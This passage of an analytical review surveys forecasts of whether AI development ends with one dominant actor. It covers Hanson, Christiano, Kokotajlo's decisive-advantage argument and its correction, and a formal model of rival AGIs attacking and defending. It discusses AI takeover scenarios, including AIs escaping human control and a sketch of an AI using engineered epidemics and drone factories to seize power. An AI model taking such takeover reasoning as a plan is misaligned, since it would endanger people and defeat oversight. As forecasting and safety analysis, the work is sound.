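Hanson doesn't think one project will pull far ahead, because progress comes from many small innovations in many places. He once compared the idea of a single project inventing superintelligence to a medieval blacksmith forging "industry" on his own. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) quotes fifteen arguments from Hanson's book. Hanson argued that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference to their performance in 60 years, that better algorithms seemed to follow from better hardware, and that a few geniuses did not produce most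 of the progress. He also likened brains to cities and economies, where many working details matter more than the general plan. He thought humans had beaten other primates mainly by sharing culture, so our success need not imply a great leap in brain design. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he made a similar point about insects, whose intelligence he thinks lies largely in doing many small things reliably in complicated surroundings.

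He also appeals to economic history. In 2023 he told Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, that any corporation is already a superintelligence of sorts, because it can do far more than one person and can improve itself. Yet no firm or city has grown to take over the world. Each depends on others for what it needs, and investors move money to wherever improvement is cheapest, which uses up the best opportunities.

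Progress in AI since then has supported some of this, as developers have improved language models largely with more computing power and many refinements. But one general training approach has produced systems that translate, write programs and do mathematics, so AI seems to need fewer separately built parts than Hanson supposed. He also expected digital copies of human brains to come before human-level software, which *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes as less likely now than in 2008. Economic history is also a limited guide, because no firm has ever been able to copy its best researchers a million times. Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected that kind of ability to break the old pattern.

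In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson gave the sudden rise and takeover of one AI "much less than one percent probability overall". Hanania reports that Hanson put the chance of a fast takeoff that ends the world at less than 1 percent. Both estimates are unconditional.

The first figure is so low partly because the scenario combines many assumptions. The technology has to advance in one large jump, improve many abilities at once and stay secret within one project. The AI has to become an agent with goals of its own, its goals have to change radically as it grows, and owners who test and monitor it have to miss the change. Dominance doesn't require the last three, since an obedient AI could make its owner all-powerful. The scenario also excludes a state or giant company that starts with a substantial share of the world's resources. The probability that some actor dominates is therefore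 at least as high as Hanson's figure, and could be much higher.

### What happens if developers keep their best models

Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on decentralised AI, defended multipolar forecasts in 2025 while conceding that they were unpopular. She observed that most plausible scenarios with short timelines, in which something close to AGI arrives within two to five years, lean heavily towards a single power. In some, a government works closely with AI companies or nationalises them, and in others one AI escapes human control. How often writers choose such an ending is weak evidence of how probable it is, and Duettmann considered the question open.

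She listed considerations on both sides. Large-scale training favours centralised projects, while openly published models and more efficient hardware favour smaller ones, and longer timelines would give small actors more time to catch up. She also described technology that might help small actors. Several organisations could train one encrypted model on their private data without exposing the model or the data, though the method does not yet work at large scale. AI agents that could read each other's code might confirm in advance that every party to an agreement would keep it, which would make it easier to form the kind of coalition Christiano expected. These are mostly proposals for bringing about a multipolar world, so they are weaker evidence of whether one will emerge by default.

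The default of several competing actors depends on Christiano's premise that inventors share their technology. An AI developer can sell its product without sharing how to make it. It can let customers send questions to a model on its own computers, or sell access to a weaker model and use its best one only for research. Hanson argued in 2014 that a project which isolates itself gives up revenue it needs to grow, but a company that sells last year's model and keeps this year's to itself can earn that revenue and still keep most of its technology secret.

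Rivals would then have to catch up through their own research or theft. Christiano told Patel that if a developer built very powerful AI and delayed its release for safety reasons, there was a good chance that someone would leak or steal the system or the techniques behind it. He warned that China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of a takeoff, and wanted laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they could secure their models and research secrets. If he is right, withheld models may spread anyway. Better security would make a reckless race less likely, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to one actor dominating.

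The premise is therefore fairly well supported if takeoff is slow. The measured gaps between leading developers are mostly months long, and a few months of secrecy give little advantage in a takeoff that lasts decades. But those measurements may understate the true lead because they mostly cover released models. In a takeoff of a few weeks, a developer could withhold its best model the whole time without having to choose between secrecy and sales. In a takeoff of about a year, much would depend on how well the developer guarded its computers and staff.

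### AI takeover without a single ruler

Christiano's latest warnings are about whether humans stay in control, not whether one actor dominates. At a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless*. If AI development continued as rapidly as possible, he thought the risk was "something like a coin flip". He hoped governments would reduce it by slowing development. In the interview with Patel, published a week later, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He did not condition any of these estimates on the length of takeoff.

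Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" as humans do today. A person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. Humans today are divided among nearly two hundred countries, so AI systems could also be divided and still fit his description. Several AIs with different goals could take control from people and then compete or bargain with one another, which would be a multipolar outcome.

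If the AIs acted together, the same takeover would leave a single actor in charge. A company or government could also dominate by using obedient AI to rule everyone else, but that would not count as an AI takeover in Christiano's sense. His estimates could therefore be higher or lower than the probability of a unipolar outcome. Hanson's views show how much the probabilities of an AI takeover and a unipolar outcome can differ. According to Hanania, Hanson predicts that artificial life will eventually conquer the Earth, even though he thinks one AI is very unlikely to do so suddenly.

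## Kokotajlo in 2019: at least 30 percent even under a slow takeoff

Kokotajlo thought Christiano was too quick to dismiss a single winner. In August 2019 he heard Christiano say that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted this forecast for the sake of argument and still estimated a "30%+ chance" that one AI project, or one AI, could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chose to. Very few published estimates give both a probability and the takeoff speed it assumes.

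The figure is a minimum with no deadline, and it covers whether a project would be able to take over the world, whether or not it did so. Kokotajlo thought that a project with a well-controlled AI might decline to take over and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects. He was more worried that the leading project's AI would have its own goals and take over by itself.

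The takeoff Kokotajlo had in mind is slow by Christiano's definition but moderate by Bostrom's. If the Industrial Revolution took roughly a century, the same amount of change at 10 to 100 times the speed would take one to ten years. Bostrom thought a takeoff at that speed could easily end with or without one dominant actor, so the two forecasts are compatible.

### Would a 30-year lead have been enough?

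Kokotajlo first argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest nation could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. To make this more precise, he used the Elo system, which rates the strength of chess players. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 90 percent of the time. By his rough ratings, Germany in 1939 was 400 points above Poland, and the Axis powers in 1941 were 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which would give them about a 15 percent chance of winning. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 was also about 400 points above the entire world of 1910.

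His evidence was mostly military. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer designs soon made those steamships obsolete too. A fighter plane could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. A few advanced countries had also divided most of the world between them, and Kokotajlo thought any one of the great powers of 1910 could have taken Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not stood in the way.

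One commenter doubted the German example, arguing that the world of 1910 could not have supplied the fuel and steel that a 1939 army needed. Kokotajlo answered that Germany could have conquered western Europe first and used its industry. The commenter also cited the American invasion of Afghanistan. The United States had a large technological lead, since most of the defenders' serious weapons dated from a war that ended in 1989, but it still failed politically. Kokotajlo accepted the example but was not sure what it implied for AI.

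The Gulf War of 1991 is a better example for him. "The Free World Must Prevail", part of the essay series *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, uses it to illustrate how decisive a lead of 20 to 30 years can be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

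But the coalition did not try to govern Iraq in 1991, and in Afghanistan the Americans tried to shape the government and failed. A lead of a few decades seems to be much more reliable for winning battles than for gaining control, and world domination requires both. An AI that could supply its own police and administrators might gain control more easily than any human army has.

Kokotajlo's examples are large countries, and another commenter pointed out that a small project would need a longer lead. Kokotajlo agreed that he should think more about this. He guessed that the Estonia of 2020 could probably have taken over the world of 1920, but he was less sure about the world of 1970. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company earns even 1 percent of the world's income, so a 30-year lead that would be enough for the United States might be too short for a company.

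### Shorter leads and better secrets

Second, if technology advances ten times as fast as it did in the industrial era, three years bring as much progress as 30 years did then. At a hundred times the speed, 0.3 years (a little under four months) are enough. Kokotajlo concluded that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive.

This assumes that production speeds up along with invention. If invention sped up tenfold and production only twofold, a leader with a three-year advantage would have designs 30 years ahead of its rivals' but relatively few finished weapons.

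In the third step, Kokotajlo used a simple model to explain how a project could stay that far ahead. In the model, projects make discoveries and either publish each one or keep it private. Every project can use all the published discoveries plus its own private ones, so the project with the most private discoveries is ahead of everyone, even if it does only a small part of the world's research. This was his answer to the objection that a single project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined.

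Private discoveries get out when employees leak them, spies steal them, or a company sells products that others can copy. Kokotajlo did not expect leaks and spying to become 10 to 100 times as fast, because they depend on people and institutions that would change much less than the technology. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. He also did not think a project would have to sell its discoveries quickly. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, was then losing around a billion dollars a year, and he thought a leading project could rely on similar funding from a parent company for about five years.

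Britain tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country. Kokotajlo thought an AI company would do better because it would have to protect one organisation for a few years, rather than an entire economy for decades.

Commenters replied to the point about money that, in an economy growing that fast, an investor who can fund the leading project this year may fall too far behind the rest of the economy to fund it next year, unless the project has been selling something. Kokotajlo found this fairly plausible but suggested that a government could solve the problem by taxing the growing economy and spending the revenue on a secret project, which again makes a state more likely to win than a company.

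He also considered whether the other projects might unite and withhold their research from the leader. He expected this to be harder than a trade embargo because he thought AI research depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. He added that if a coalition succeeded, it would in effect be a single project that might itself dominate. But a coalition that included most of the world's governments would be a very different winner from one company, so this second reply supports the original claim less than it seems to.

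Kokotajlo ended with an example in which the leading project starts a year ahead, and spying and leaks narrow the gap to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the speed of that era, they equal only 5 to 50 years. By his standard of 30 years, a six-month lead would be decisive only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as in the industrial era.

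### The error: ideas and clock time

A few months after publishing the post, Kokotajlo noticed a more serious mistake, which he said none of the critical comments had caught. He had confused two ways of measuring a lead, as he explained in early 2021 in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). An idea lead is the number of useful private discoveries the leader has and the runner-up lacks. A clock-time lead is how long the runner-up needs to get to where the leader is now.

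Suppose that projects gain 100 ideas a year and the leader has 100 private ones. The runner-up needs a year to catch up. If progress then speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year and the leader still has 100 private ideas, its lead shrinks to about five weeks, even if nobody steals any ideas.

Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If every project keeps all its ideas private, the distance between the cars grows, but the second stays three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, so the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks a great deal.

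The table shows his model with example numbers. The leader starts 100 ideas ahead, and each project's own research speeds up in proportion to the number of ideas it can use.

| Source of the leader's new ideas | Lead at 100 ideas a year | Lead at 1,000 ideas a year |
|---|---|---|
| All from private research | 100 ideas, or one year | 1,000 ideas, or one year |
| 10 percent private, 90 percent public | 100 ideas, or one year | About 126 ideas, or six and a half weeks |

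In the second row, only private research can widen the gap, so the gap grows at a tenth the rate of the leader's whole stock of ideas. When the stock has grown tenfold, the gap has grown by a factor of 10^0.1, or about 1.26.

Kokotajlo concluded that if a leader does only a small part of the world's research, keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff is almost as hard as it would have been to stretch a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century. He told a commenter that the corrected argument pointed to nearly the opposite of his original conclusion: the more widely research is spread, the less likely a decisive advantage becomes. He still thought such an advantage was possible but did not replace the 30 percent with a new number. The figure is therefore mainly a record of his judgement in 2019, since the argument he gave for it does not support it.

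### How long would the secrets have to last?

The correction doesn't settle the matter, because the lead that a project needs also shrinks as progress speeds up. If it shrinks in exact proportion, as Kokotajlo assumed, the number of private ideas needed stays the same:

30 years × 100 ideas a year = 3 years × 1,000 ideas a year = 0.3 years × 10,000 ideas a year = 3,000 ideas

One commenter asked whether the ability to dominate would depend on the idea lead rather than on clock time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that a model built on idea leads would probably be better than his. It then matters whether any project can accumulate 3,000 private ideas, which depends on how many it discovers each year and how long each one stays secret. A project that makes 300 private discoveries a year and keeps each one secret for ten years will accumulate 3,000. The next table shows how long the average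 discovery would have to stay secret, assuming the runner-up has no secrets of its own.

| Leader's share of all new ideas | At 100 ideas a year | At 1,000 ideas a year | At 10,000 ideas a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 300 years | 30 years | 3 years |
| 30 percent | 100 years | 10 years | 1 year |
| 100 percent | 30 years | 3 years | 0.3 years |

The bottom row reproduces the leads in Kokotajlo's original argument, which in effect treated the leader as the source of all progress. In every row, faster progress shortens the time that secrets have to last. A faster takeoff therefore helps the leader if leaks and thefts take as long as they do now, but not if they speed up as much as research does. A commenter thought they would speed up less than research because they depend more on social changes than on technology. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader and predicted that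 a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in earlier periods of accelerating growth. He did not know whether the effect would be strong enough to make up for shorter leads in clock time.

In the same review he suggested that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. Based on the table, 30 percent looks like the bare minimum. A takeoff that covers a century of industrial-era progress lasts ten years at 1,000 ideas a year and one year at 10,000. In both cases, a company with a 30 percent share reaches 3,000 private ideas only if it keeps practically every discovery secret throughout. If a second company does 20 percent of the research and keeps its own secrets, the leader's advantage over it grows only as fast as in the 10 percent row. The 30 percent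 figure is more believable if the leader's share rises as its AI improves.

Kokotajlo has since reported evidence that secrecy is poor. In an interview recorded in September 2025, he told Luisa Rodriguez that security staff at leading AI companies assumed the Chinese Communist Party had probably already penetrated their companies and could take anything it really wanted. He said the companies had not adopted stronger protections because these would slow them down in their race with one another. If he is right, an American company might still keep its methods from its American competitors, but it could hardly count on a long lead over China.

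### Countries, and companies that capture them

Christiano agreed with part of Kokotajlo's conclusion. He replied that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would tend to happen over shorter periods as progress accelerated. But he rejected the same conclusion for companies. He argued that a project with more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large part of the world's spending, and would look more like a coalition of states than a company.

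Given this concession, someone who accepts Christiano's general case for several competing actors may still expect one country to dominate.

Kokotajlo replied in his review that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the American government rather than fighting the United States. The company would use lobbying and activism, made more effective by its technology, and perhaps some dirty tricks. He usually also imagined that AIs had already taken over the company.

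For a company to win in this way, its country has to pull ahead of the others and the company has to gain control of the country. For example, if the first had a 40 percent chance, and the second had a 25 percent chance given the first, the chance of both would be 10 percent. Gaining control of the country may be more likely than it looks, because the AI that puts a country ahead could also be very good at domestic politics. But the government might seize the company first.

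### One weapon may be enough

Three years before Kokotajlo's post, the AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala argued in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that a general lead in technology might be the wrong thing to measure. He pointed out that an AI needs only a way of attacking that beats humans' defences and the skills to survive afterwards, which it could have without surpassing them at everything. A hard takeoff, in which an AI quickly becomes vastly better than people in every respect, would provide both but might not be necessary.

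In his example, an AI becomes better at biological warfare than humans are at defending against it, and moderately good at logistics and production. It causes deadly epidemics, then uses legally purchased drone factories to build its own infrastructure and take over abandoned human facilities. Sotala drew on the security expert Bruce Schneier's argument that attackers often benefit from new technology before defenders do, because they adapt faster and don't have to follow laws or procedures. Defenders also have to stop every attack, since one success is enough for an attacker. But Schneier added that society has mostly won in the end, because attackers could not do enough damage to bring it down.

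How capable the AI must be depends partly on its goals. An AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi might be willing to destroy civilisation to remove a possible threat. One that cared about the happiness of people now alive would need a gentler method, which would probably take more skill. Any AI that relied on human-run power stations would also need to be able to replace them before it attacked, unless it expected humans to destroy it anyway and took the risk. One reader noted that this obstacle will shrink as people automate more of their infrastructure.

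Sotala gave no probability. If he is right, a project might need far fewer than 3,000 private ideas, as long as they were the right ones, and a lead of a few months could be decisive even in a takeoff lasting many years. But an advantage for attackers could also help a runner-up, which might be able to build the same weapon even if it were slightly less capable than the leader. Each could then destroy the other, and neither could safely dominate.

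The argument also applies better to an AI than to a company or a state. Governments avoid using engineered diseases partly because these could spread back to their own people, but an AI can't catch them. Destroying an opponent is also easier than ruling one. Destruction might be enough for an AI that had no use for people, but not for a government that wanted taxes and obedience.

### Kokotajlo's later forecasts

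By the time he wrote the review, Kokotajlo had become less interested in decisive advantages and more interested in points of no return, after which people can no longer prevent a bad outcome even if no AI has yet taken power. He thought the most plausible disaster was a kind of coup, in which powerful AI systems join together and overthrow the humans in charge.

His more recent statements about dominance include no numerical probabilities. In September 2025, after co-writing the scenario AI 2027, he spoke of one to five companies, each running a million copies of up to three of its smartest AIs, so that perhaps ten minds would decide almost everything. In July 2026, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he spoke of one to three companies. His median forecast was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. He thought just one nation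 would probably have superintelligence at first.

He also suggested that if companies kept racing one another in secret, only a few might have large numbers of superintelligent AIs for a time, and they might be able to destroy their competitors. If those companies were all in one country, that country could destroy its rivals too. It would have a strong reason to do so, because its rivals would eventually catch up, and he considered it quite plausible that it would.

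These forecasts point more clearly to one dominant country than to one dominant company. They also depend on humans staying in charge, but Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AIs are more likely than not to turn on people. He tied the forecasts to secrecy and racing, and did not make separate ones for takeoffs of different lengths.

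## A 2023 model in which takeoff time drops out

Kokotajlo's 30 percent estimate depended on a rule of thumb about how many years ahead in technology a leader would need to be. *The Polarity Problem* (2023), by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, instead compares the time a leading AI needs to attack its rival with the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. In its simplest model, the length of takeoff does not affect who wins.

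They wrote the paper during a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The center's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* lists it as a draft from 23 May 2023, and it does not seem to have appeared in a journal since. The center's page on Kirk-Giannini names a journal for another paper by the two philosophers but not for this one.

The "polarity problem" is to work out the probability that a single AI will shape the future, given that at least one AGI exists that plans strategically and seeks power. The model's probabilities are therefore conditional on such an AGI existing, but not on takeoff speed. They concern rivalry between AIs, not between companies or states. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein thought a conflict between AIs and people would look more like a conventional war and need a different model.

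Some people hoped for several AIs rather than one. If each new AGI had a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, a single dominant AGI would probably not share them, but about a tenth of a large population of AGIs would. This reasoning works only if the AGIs' values vary independently, but developers who use similar methods might all succeed or all fail.

### The four durations

| Duration | What it measures |
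|---|---|
| Takeoff time, *T* | From when an AGI comes into existence to when it is pursuing its goals autonomously and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence |
| Lag time, *L* | From the start of the first AGI's takeoff to the start of the second's |
| Attack time, *A* | How long an AGI needs after its takeoff to plan and carry out an attack |
| Defence time, *D* | How long an AGI needs after its takeoff to plan and complete a defence |

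An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence ready. Takeoff in this sense can end well before superintelligence, so it may be shorter than takeoff in Bostrom's sense.

The simplest version has only two AGIs, and both know which of them is ahead. The leader attacks and the runner-up defends, each as soon as it can. An attack succeeds if and only if the target has not finished its defence. Each AGI acts once, without knowing what the other has chosen, and they cannot bargain. Takeoff takes the same amount of time for both.

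If we count from the start of the leader's takeoff, its attack comes at *T* + *A*. The runner-up starts later by *L*, so its defence is ready at *L* + *T* + *D*. The leader wins if its attack comes first:

*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*

Takeoff time is on both sides and cancels:

*A* < *L* + *D*

Suppose an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 20 and the lag is 90. If takeoff lasts a week, the attack comes on day 37, but the defence would not be ready until day 117. If takeoff lasts ten years, both dates come almost ten years later and the leader still wins by 80 days.

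The condition can also be written *A* − *D* < *L*, meaning the leader wins if its head start is longer than the difference between the time it takes to attack and the time it takes to defend. If attack and defence take equally long, even an hour's head start is enough.

### Turning durations into probabilities

Nobody knows these durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein proposed two ways of working with guesses. One is to assign a probability to each of the six possible orderings of the three that matter (the lag, the attack time and the defence time). The leader is sure to win in the four orderings where the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. Their example is someone who expects a lag of months and attacks and defences that take days, with defences taking about half as long as attacks.

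| Order, longest first | Probability in the example | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the exact lengths |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the exact lengths |

The first four rows add up to 0.92. The leader's probability of winning is at least this high, because it may also win in the other two rows. An attack that takes 10 days succeeds if the lag is 6 days and the defence takes 5, for a total of 11, but fails if the lag is 4 days and the defence takes 3, for a total of 7.

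The 0.92 is an illustration rather than a forecast. It mostly reflects its inputs, which put 90 percent of the probability on orderings in which the lag is longest. Someone who expected slow attacks, quick defences and a short lag would get a bound far below 0.92.

The other way is to give each duration a probability distribution. If the three are independent and normally distributed, the leader's margin, *L* + *D* − *A*, is also normally distributed. Its mean is the mean lag plus the mean defence time minus the mean attack time, and its variance is the sum of the three variances. The probability of a single winner is the probability that the margin is above zero. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein gave two examples, in which this probability is almost 1 and about 0.003.

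The next table shows three more cases. N(30, 10) means a normal distribution with a mean of 30 days and a standard deviation of 10. The numbers are invented to show how the model behaves.

| Lag | Attack | Defence | Leader's margin | Chance of a single winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(90, 30) | N(30, 10) | N(20, 5) | N(80, 32) | About 99 percent |
| N(10, 3) | N(30, 10) | N(20, 5) | N(0, 11.6) | 50 percent |
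| N(10, 3) | N(30, 10) | N(5, 2) | N(−15, 10.6) | About 8 percent |

Shortening the lag halves the chance of a single winner, and a quicker defence then removes most of the remaining chance. With the original 90-day lag, the quicker defence would hardly have helped, because the leader would still have won about 98 percent of the time. Better defences therefore matter mainly when rivals are close together.

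Attack and defence times are probably not independent, since an AI that is good at finding weaknesses could use that skill both to attack and to defend. If the times were perfectly correlated, the 8 percent in the last row would drop to about 4, but the choice of means affects the result far more.

### Which durations are realistic?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein made what they called a provisional case that defences are fairly likely to take longer than attacks, and that lags are fairly likely to last longer than attacks. Either condition would be enough for a single winner. They did not give numerical probabilities.

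The paper's evidence on attack and defence comes from computer security research. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find one at random. The chance that they find the same one is 1 percent, so the attacker almost always has a way in. The defender becomes safe only after finding and repairing most or all of the flaws. Investment can therefore favour attackers when it is low and defenders when it is high. The paper cites work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe for this pattern, as well as a more sceptical study of whether attackers have the advantage at all.

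Two leading AIs would presumably invest heavily in security, so evidence from low levels of investment is less relevant. If their developers trained them in similar ways, they might also find the same flaws first, and the defender would then repair the flaws the attacker had found more often than chance suggests. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues for cooperation between nations, treats it as still unknown whether attack or defence has the advantage in AI-driven hacking. That seems a fairer reading of the evidence than a strong presumption in favour of the attacker.

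The lag depends partly on how many developers there are and on whether progress is smooth. If AGI requires an unpredictable jump in ability, the second developer could make that jump long after the first. Theft can shorten the lag. According to *Against racing to AGI*, even operations less ambitious than stealing a whole model could erase much of a developer's lead.

An attack that takes a few days would be shorter than every lag in Bostrom's table of Cold War technologies, but one that requires new factories might take longer than some of them.

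### How takeoff speed comes back

Takeoff time cancels out only if changing the takeoff speed doesn't affect the other three durations. The paper notes that AIs that are more advanced at the end of takeoff would attack and defend faster. Some of the progress that Bostrom counts as takeoff can also happen while the AI prepares its attack, so a faster takeoff in his sense may shorten the attack time in this model.

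One of the paper's proposals for preventing a single winner is to limit the resources available to AIs, which slows both attack and defence but doesn't lengthen the lag. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51. The defence is ready after 50 + 51 = 101 days, so the leader wins by a day. If the limits make attacking and defending both take 50 percent longer, the attack takes 150 days and the defence is ready after 75 + 51 = 126, so the runner-up survives.

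Faster AIs have the opposite effect. With a lag of 20 days, an attack that takes 100 days fails against a defence that takes 50, because the defence is ready after 20 + 50 = 70 days. If both become five times as fast and the lag stays the same, the attack takes 20 days and the defence is ready after 20 + 10 = 30, so the leader wins.

The lag may shrink too, as in Kokotajlo's corrected model. Suppose a tenfold acceleration cuts a 90-day lag to 9 days. If attack and defence still take 100 and 50 days because they depend on factories, the leader wins with a 90-day lag but not with a 9-day lag. If attack and defence also become ten times as fast, all three durations shrink in proportion and the leader still wins. So faster progress helps the leader if it speeds up attacks and defences more than it shortens the lag, and can help the runner-up if it mainly shortens the lag.

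Speed also matters if the two AIs need different amounts of time for takeoff. Call these *T*₁ for the leader and *T*₂ for the runner-up. The condition becomes:

*A* < *L* + *D* + (*T*₂ − *T*₁)

If the runner-up's takeoff lasts 30 days longer than the leader's, the chance of a single winner in the 8 percent case rises to about 92 percent. A constant percentage difference in takeoff time matters more in a slow takeoff. If the runner-up needs 20 percent longer than the leader, it falls another day and a half behind when the leader's takeoff lasts a week, 73 days when it lasts a year, and four years when it lasts twenty. But if the runner-up is the faster developer, a slow takeoff gives it more time to overtake the leader.

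Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mentioned one reason for such differences. Making an AI safe may slow it down or make it less capable, which is known as the alignment tax. A project that starts ten days ahead but spends thirty more days on safety than a careless rival would finish takeoff twenty days behind, and the rival could then attack first.

Bostrom's comparison between the lag and the length of takeoff matters again if a rival is easier to attack before its AI exists. Suppose the leading AI could disable a laboratory run by humans in 10 days but would need 100 days to defeat a finished AGI. With a lag of 90 days and a defence that takes 5 days, the leader is too slow to defeat a finished rival. If takeoff lasts a week, the leader can disable the laboratory by day 17, well before the rival's takeoff would begin on day 90. If takeoff lasts a year, the rival is already nine months into its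 own takeoff when the leader becomes able to attack. In this example, any takeoff shorter than 80 days ends with a single winner.

The authors also disagreed with Bostrom about the shape of takeoff. He expected a leader to pull away if progress sped up towards the end. In their model, such a speed-up has no effect, because a finished defence stops every attack, however much more capable the attacker is. This is a very strong assumption, since defenders of real computer systems have to keep repairing new flaws, and a defence that stops an equally capable attacker may not stop one a hundred times as capable.

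The authors acknowledged that the shape of takeoff could matter if attacks succeeded only with some probability. They suggested borrowing a formula from economists who study conflict, in which each side's chance depends on the resources it commits. If *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the computing power that the leader and the runner-up spend on the conflict, and *m* sets how much an advantage counts, then

chance that the leader wins = *C*₁^*m* / (*C*₁^*m* + *C*₂^*m*)

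Bostrom's accelerating model gives the ratio if we substitute capability for computing power. With *m* = 1, a leader six months ahead has a 56 percent chance of winning at the crossover, when it is 1.26 times as capable as its rival, and a 99.6 percent chance once the ratio reaches 260. The leader would do better to wait, and how long depends on the speed of takeoff.

### AIs that can choose not to attack

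In the simplest model, the leader attacks even when it is almost certain to fail. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then allowed each AI to choose the action with the highest expected value. If the leader gives its attack a probability *p* of succeeding, it attacks when

*p* × value of victory + (1 − *p*) × value of failure > value of not attacking

They thought victory would be worth far more to an AI than not attacking or failing, and that failure would be somewhat worse than not attacking. For example, if victory is worth 100, not attacking 20 and failure 0, the leader attacks when its chance of success is above 20 percent. If failure is worth −100 instead, perhaps because other AIs would retaliate or refuse to trade, the chance has to be above 60 percent.

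Suppose the leader's beliefs match the three cases above and its rival always defends. With a 99 percent chance of success, the leader attacks at either threshold. With an 8 percent chance, it never attacks, so the probability of a single winner falls to zero. With a 50 percent chance, it attacks only if failure would do little damage. More damaging failure therefore makes a single winner less likely, much as a more destructive war would raise the threshold for a nuclear first strike in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

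The runner-up can also choose whether to defend itself, and if it didn't, the leader could win even with a slow attack. The authors considered this unlikely. The runner-up would lose far less by preparing a defence than by being permanently disempowered, so it should defend itself even if it has only a small chance of finishing in time. Overall, the authors expected that leaders would almost always attack and runners-up would almost always defend, unless a failed attack carried a substantial penalty.

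The model gives much the same result when either AI can attack or defend. The runner-up's attack would succeed only if *A* + *L* < *D*, that is, if it could start late and still strike before the leader finished a defence. It would also be exposed to the leader's attack while preparing its own.

The paper suggests several ways to make an attack less attractive. Developers could build AIs that care mostly about the near future, and so gain less from controlling everything later. They could also limit what each AI knows about its rivals' abilities, which would make a leader less confident of winning. Political scientists often expect such secrecy to make war more likely, because it prevents rivals from agreeing on who is stronger and settling on that basis. The advice to limit what AIs know about each other therefore depends on the paper's assumption that AIs cannot bargain.

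### AIs that don't know who is ahead

The leader's confidence also depends on knowing that it is the leader. An AI might know that it and its rival are six months apart in development but think either is equally likely to be ahead. An attack is then less likely to succeed. The AI also has to worry that the rival will strike first, which makes defence more valuable. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concluded that this uncertainty discourages attacks and makes a multipolar outcome more likely.

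The effect is weaker if the lag is long. Suppose again that an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 20 and the lag is 90. The second AI would have a defence ready 110 days after the leader's takeoff ended, but the leader could strike after 30. Defending wouldn't save the second AI, so an AI that fears being second has little reason to defend. If it turns out to be first, attacking would win. With a lag of 10 days and a defence that takes 5, the second AI's defence would be ready after 15 days, before the leader could strike, so defending would protect an AI in either position. Fortunately, AIs are probably least sure of the order when they are close together, which is also when defending works.

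More rivals also make a single winner less likely, because the leader has to defeat all of them. It may have to divide its resources among several attacks, and any rival it doesn't defeat could attack it later. If it had a 50 percent chance of defeating each of three rivals and the outcomes were independent, it would have a 12.5 percent chance of defeating all three.

The chances would not really be independent, because a leader with an unusually quick attack would have an advantage over every rival. In the second case in the table, the leader has a 50 percent chance of beating one rival, and about a 33 percent chance of beating three equally close rivals if the same attack time applies to all of them. Rivals much further behind would lower the leader's chance less, since the leader could reach them before they had any defence.

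Differences among the rivals also matter. If they all run on the same software, one flaw might expose all of them at once. If each has its own weaknesses, the leader needs a separate plan for each, and its attack takes longer. The authors therefore listed greater variety among AIs as a way to prevent a single winner, but were unsure whether it would make people safer overall. Variety might prevent researchers from aligning all the systems with one method, and having more AGI projects would make it harder for humanity to agree not to build power-seeking AIs.

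### More options for the leader, and deals between rivals

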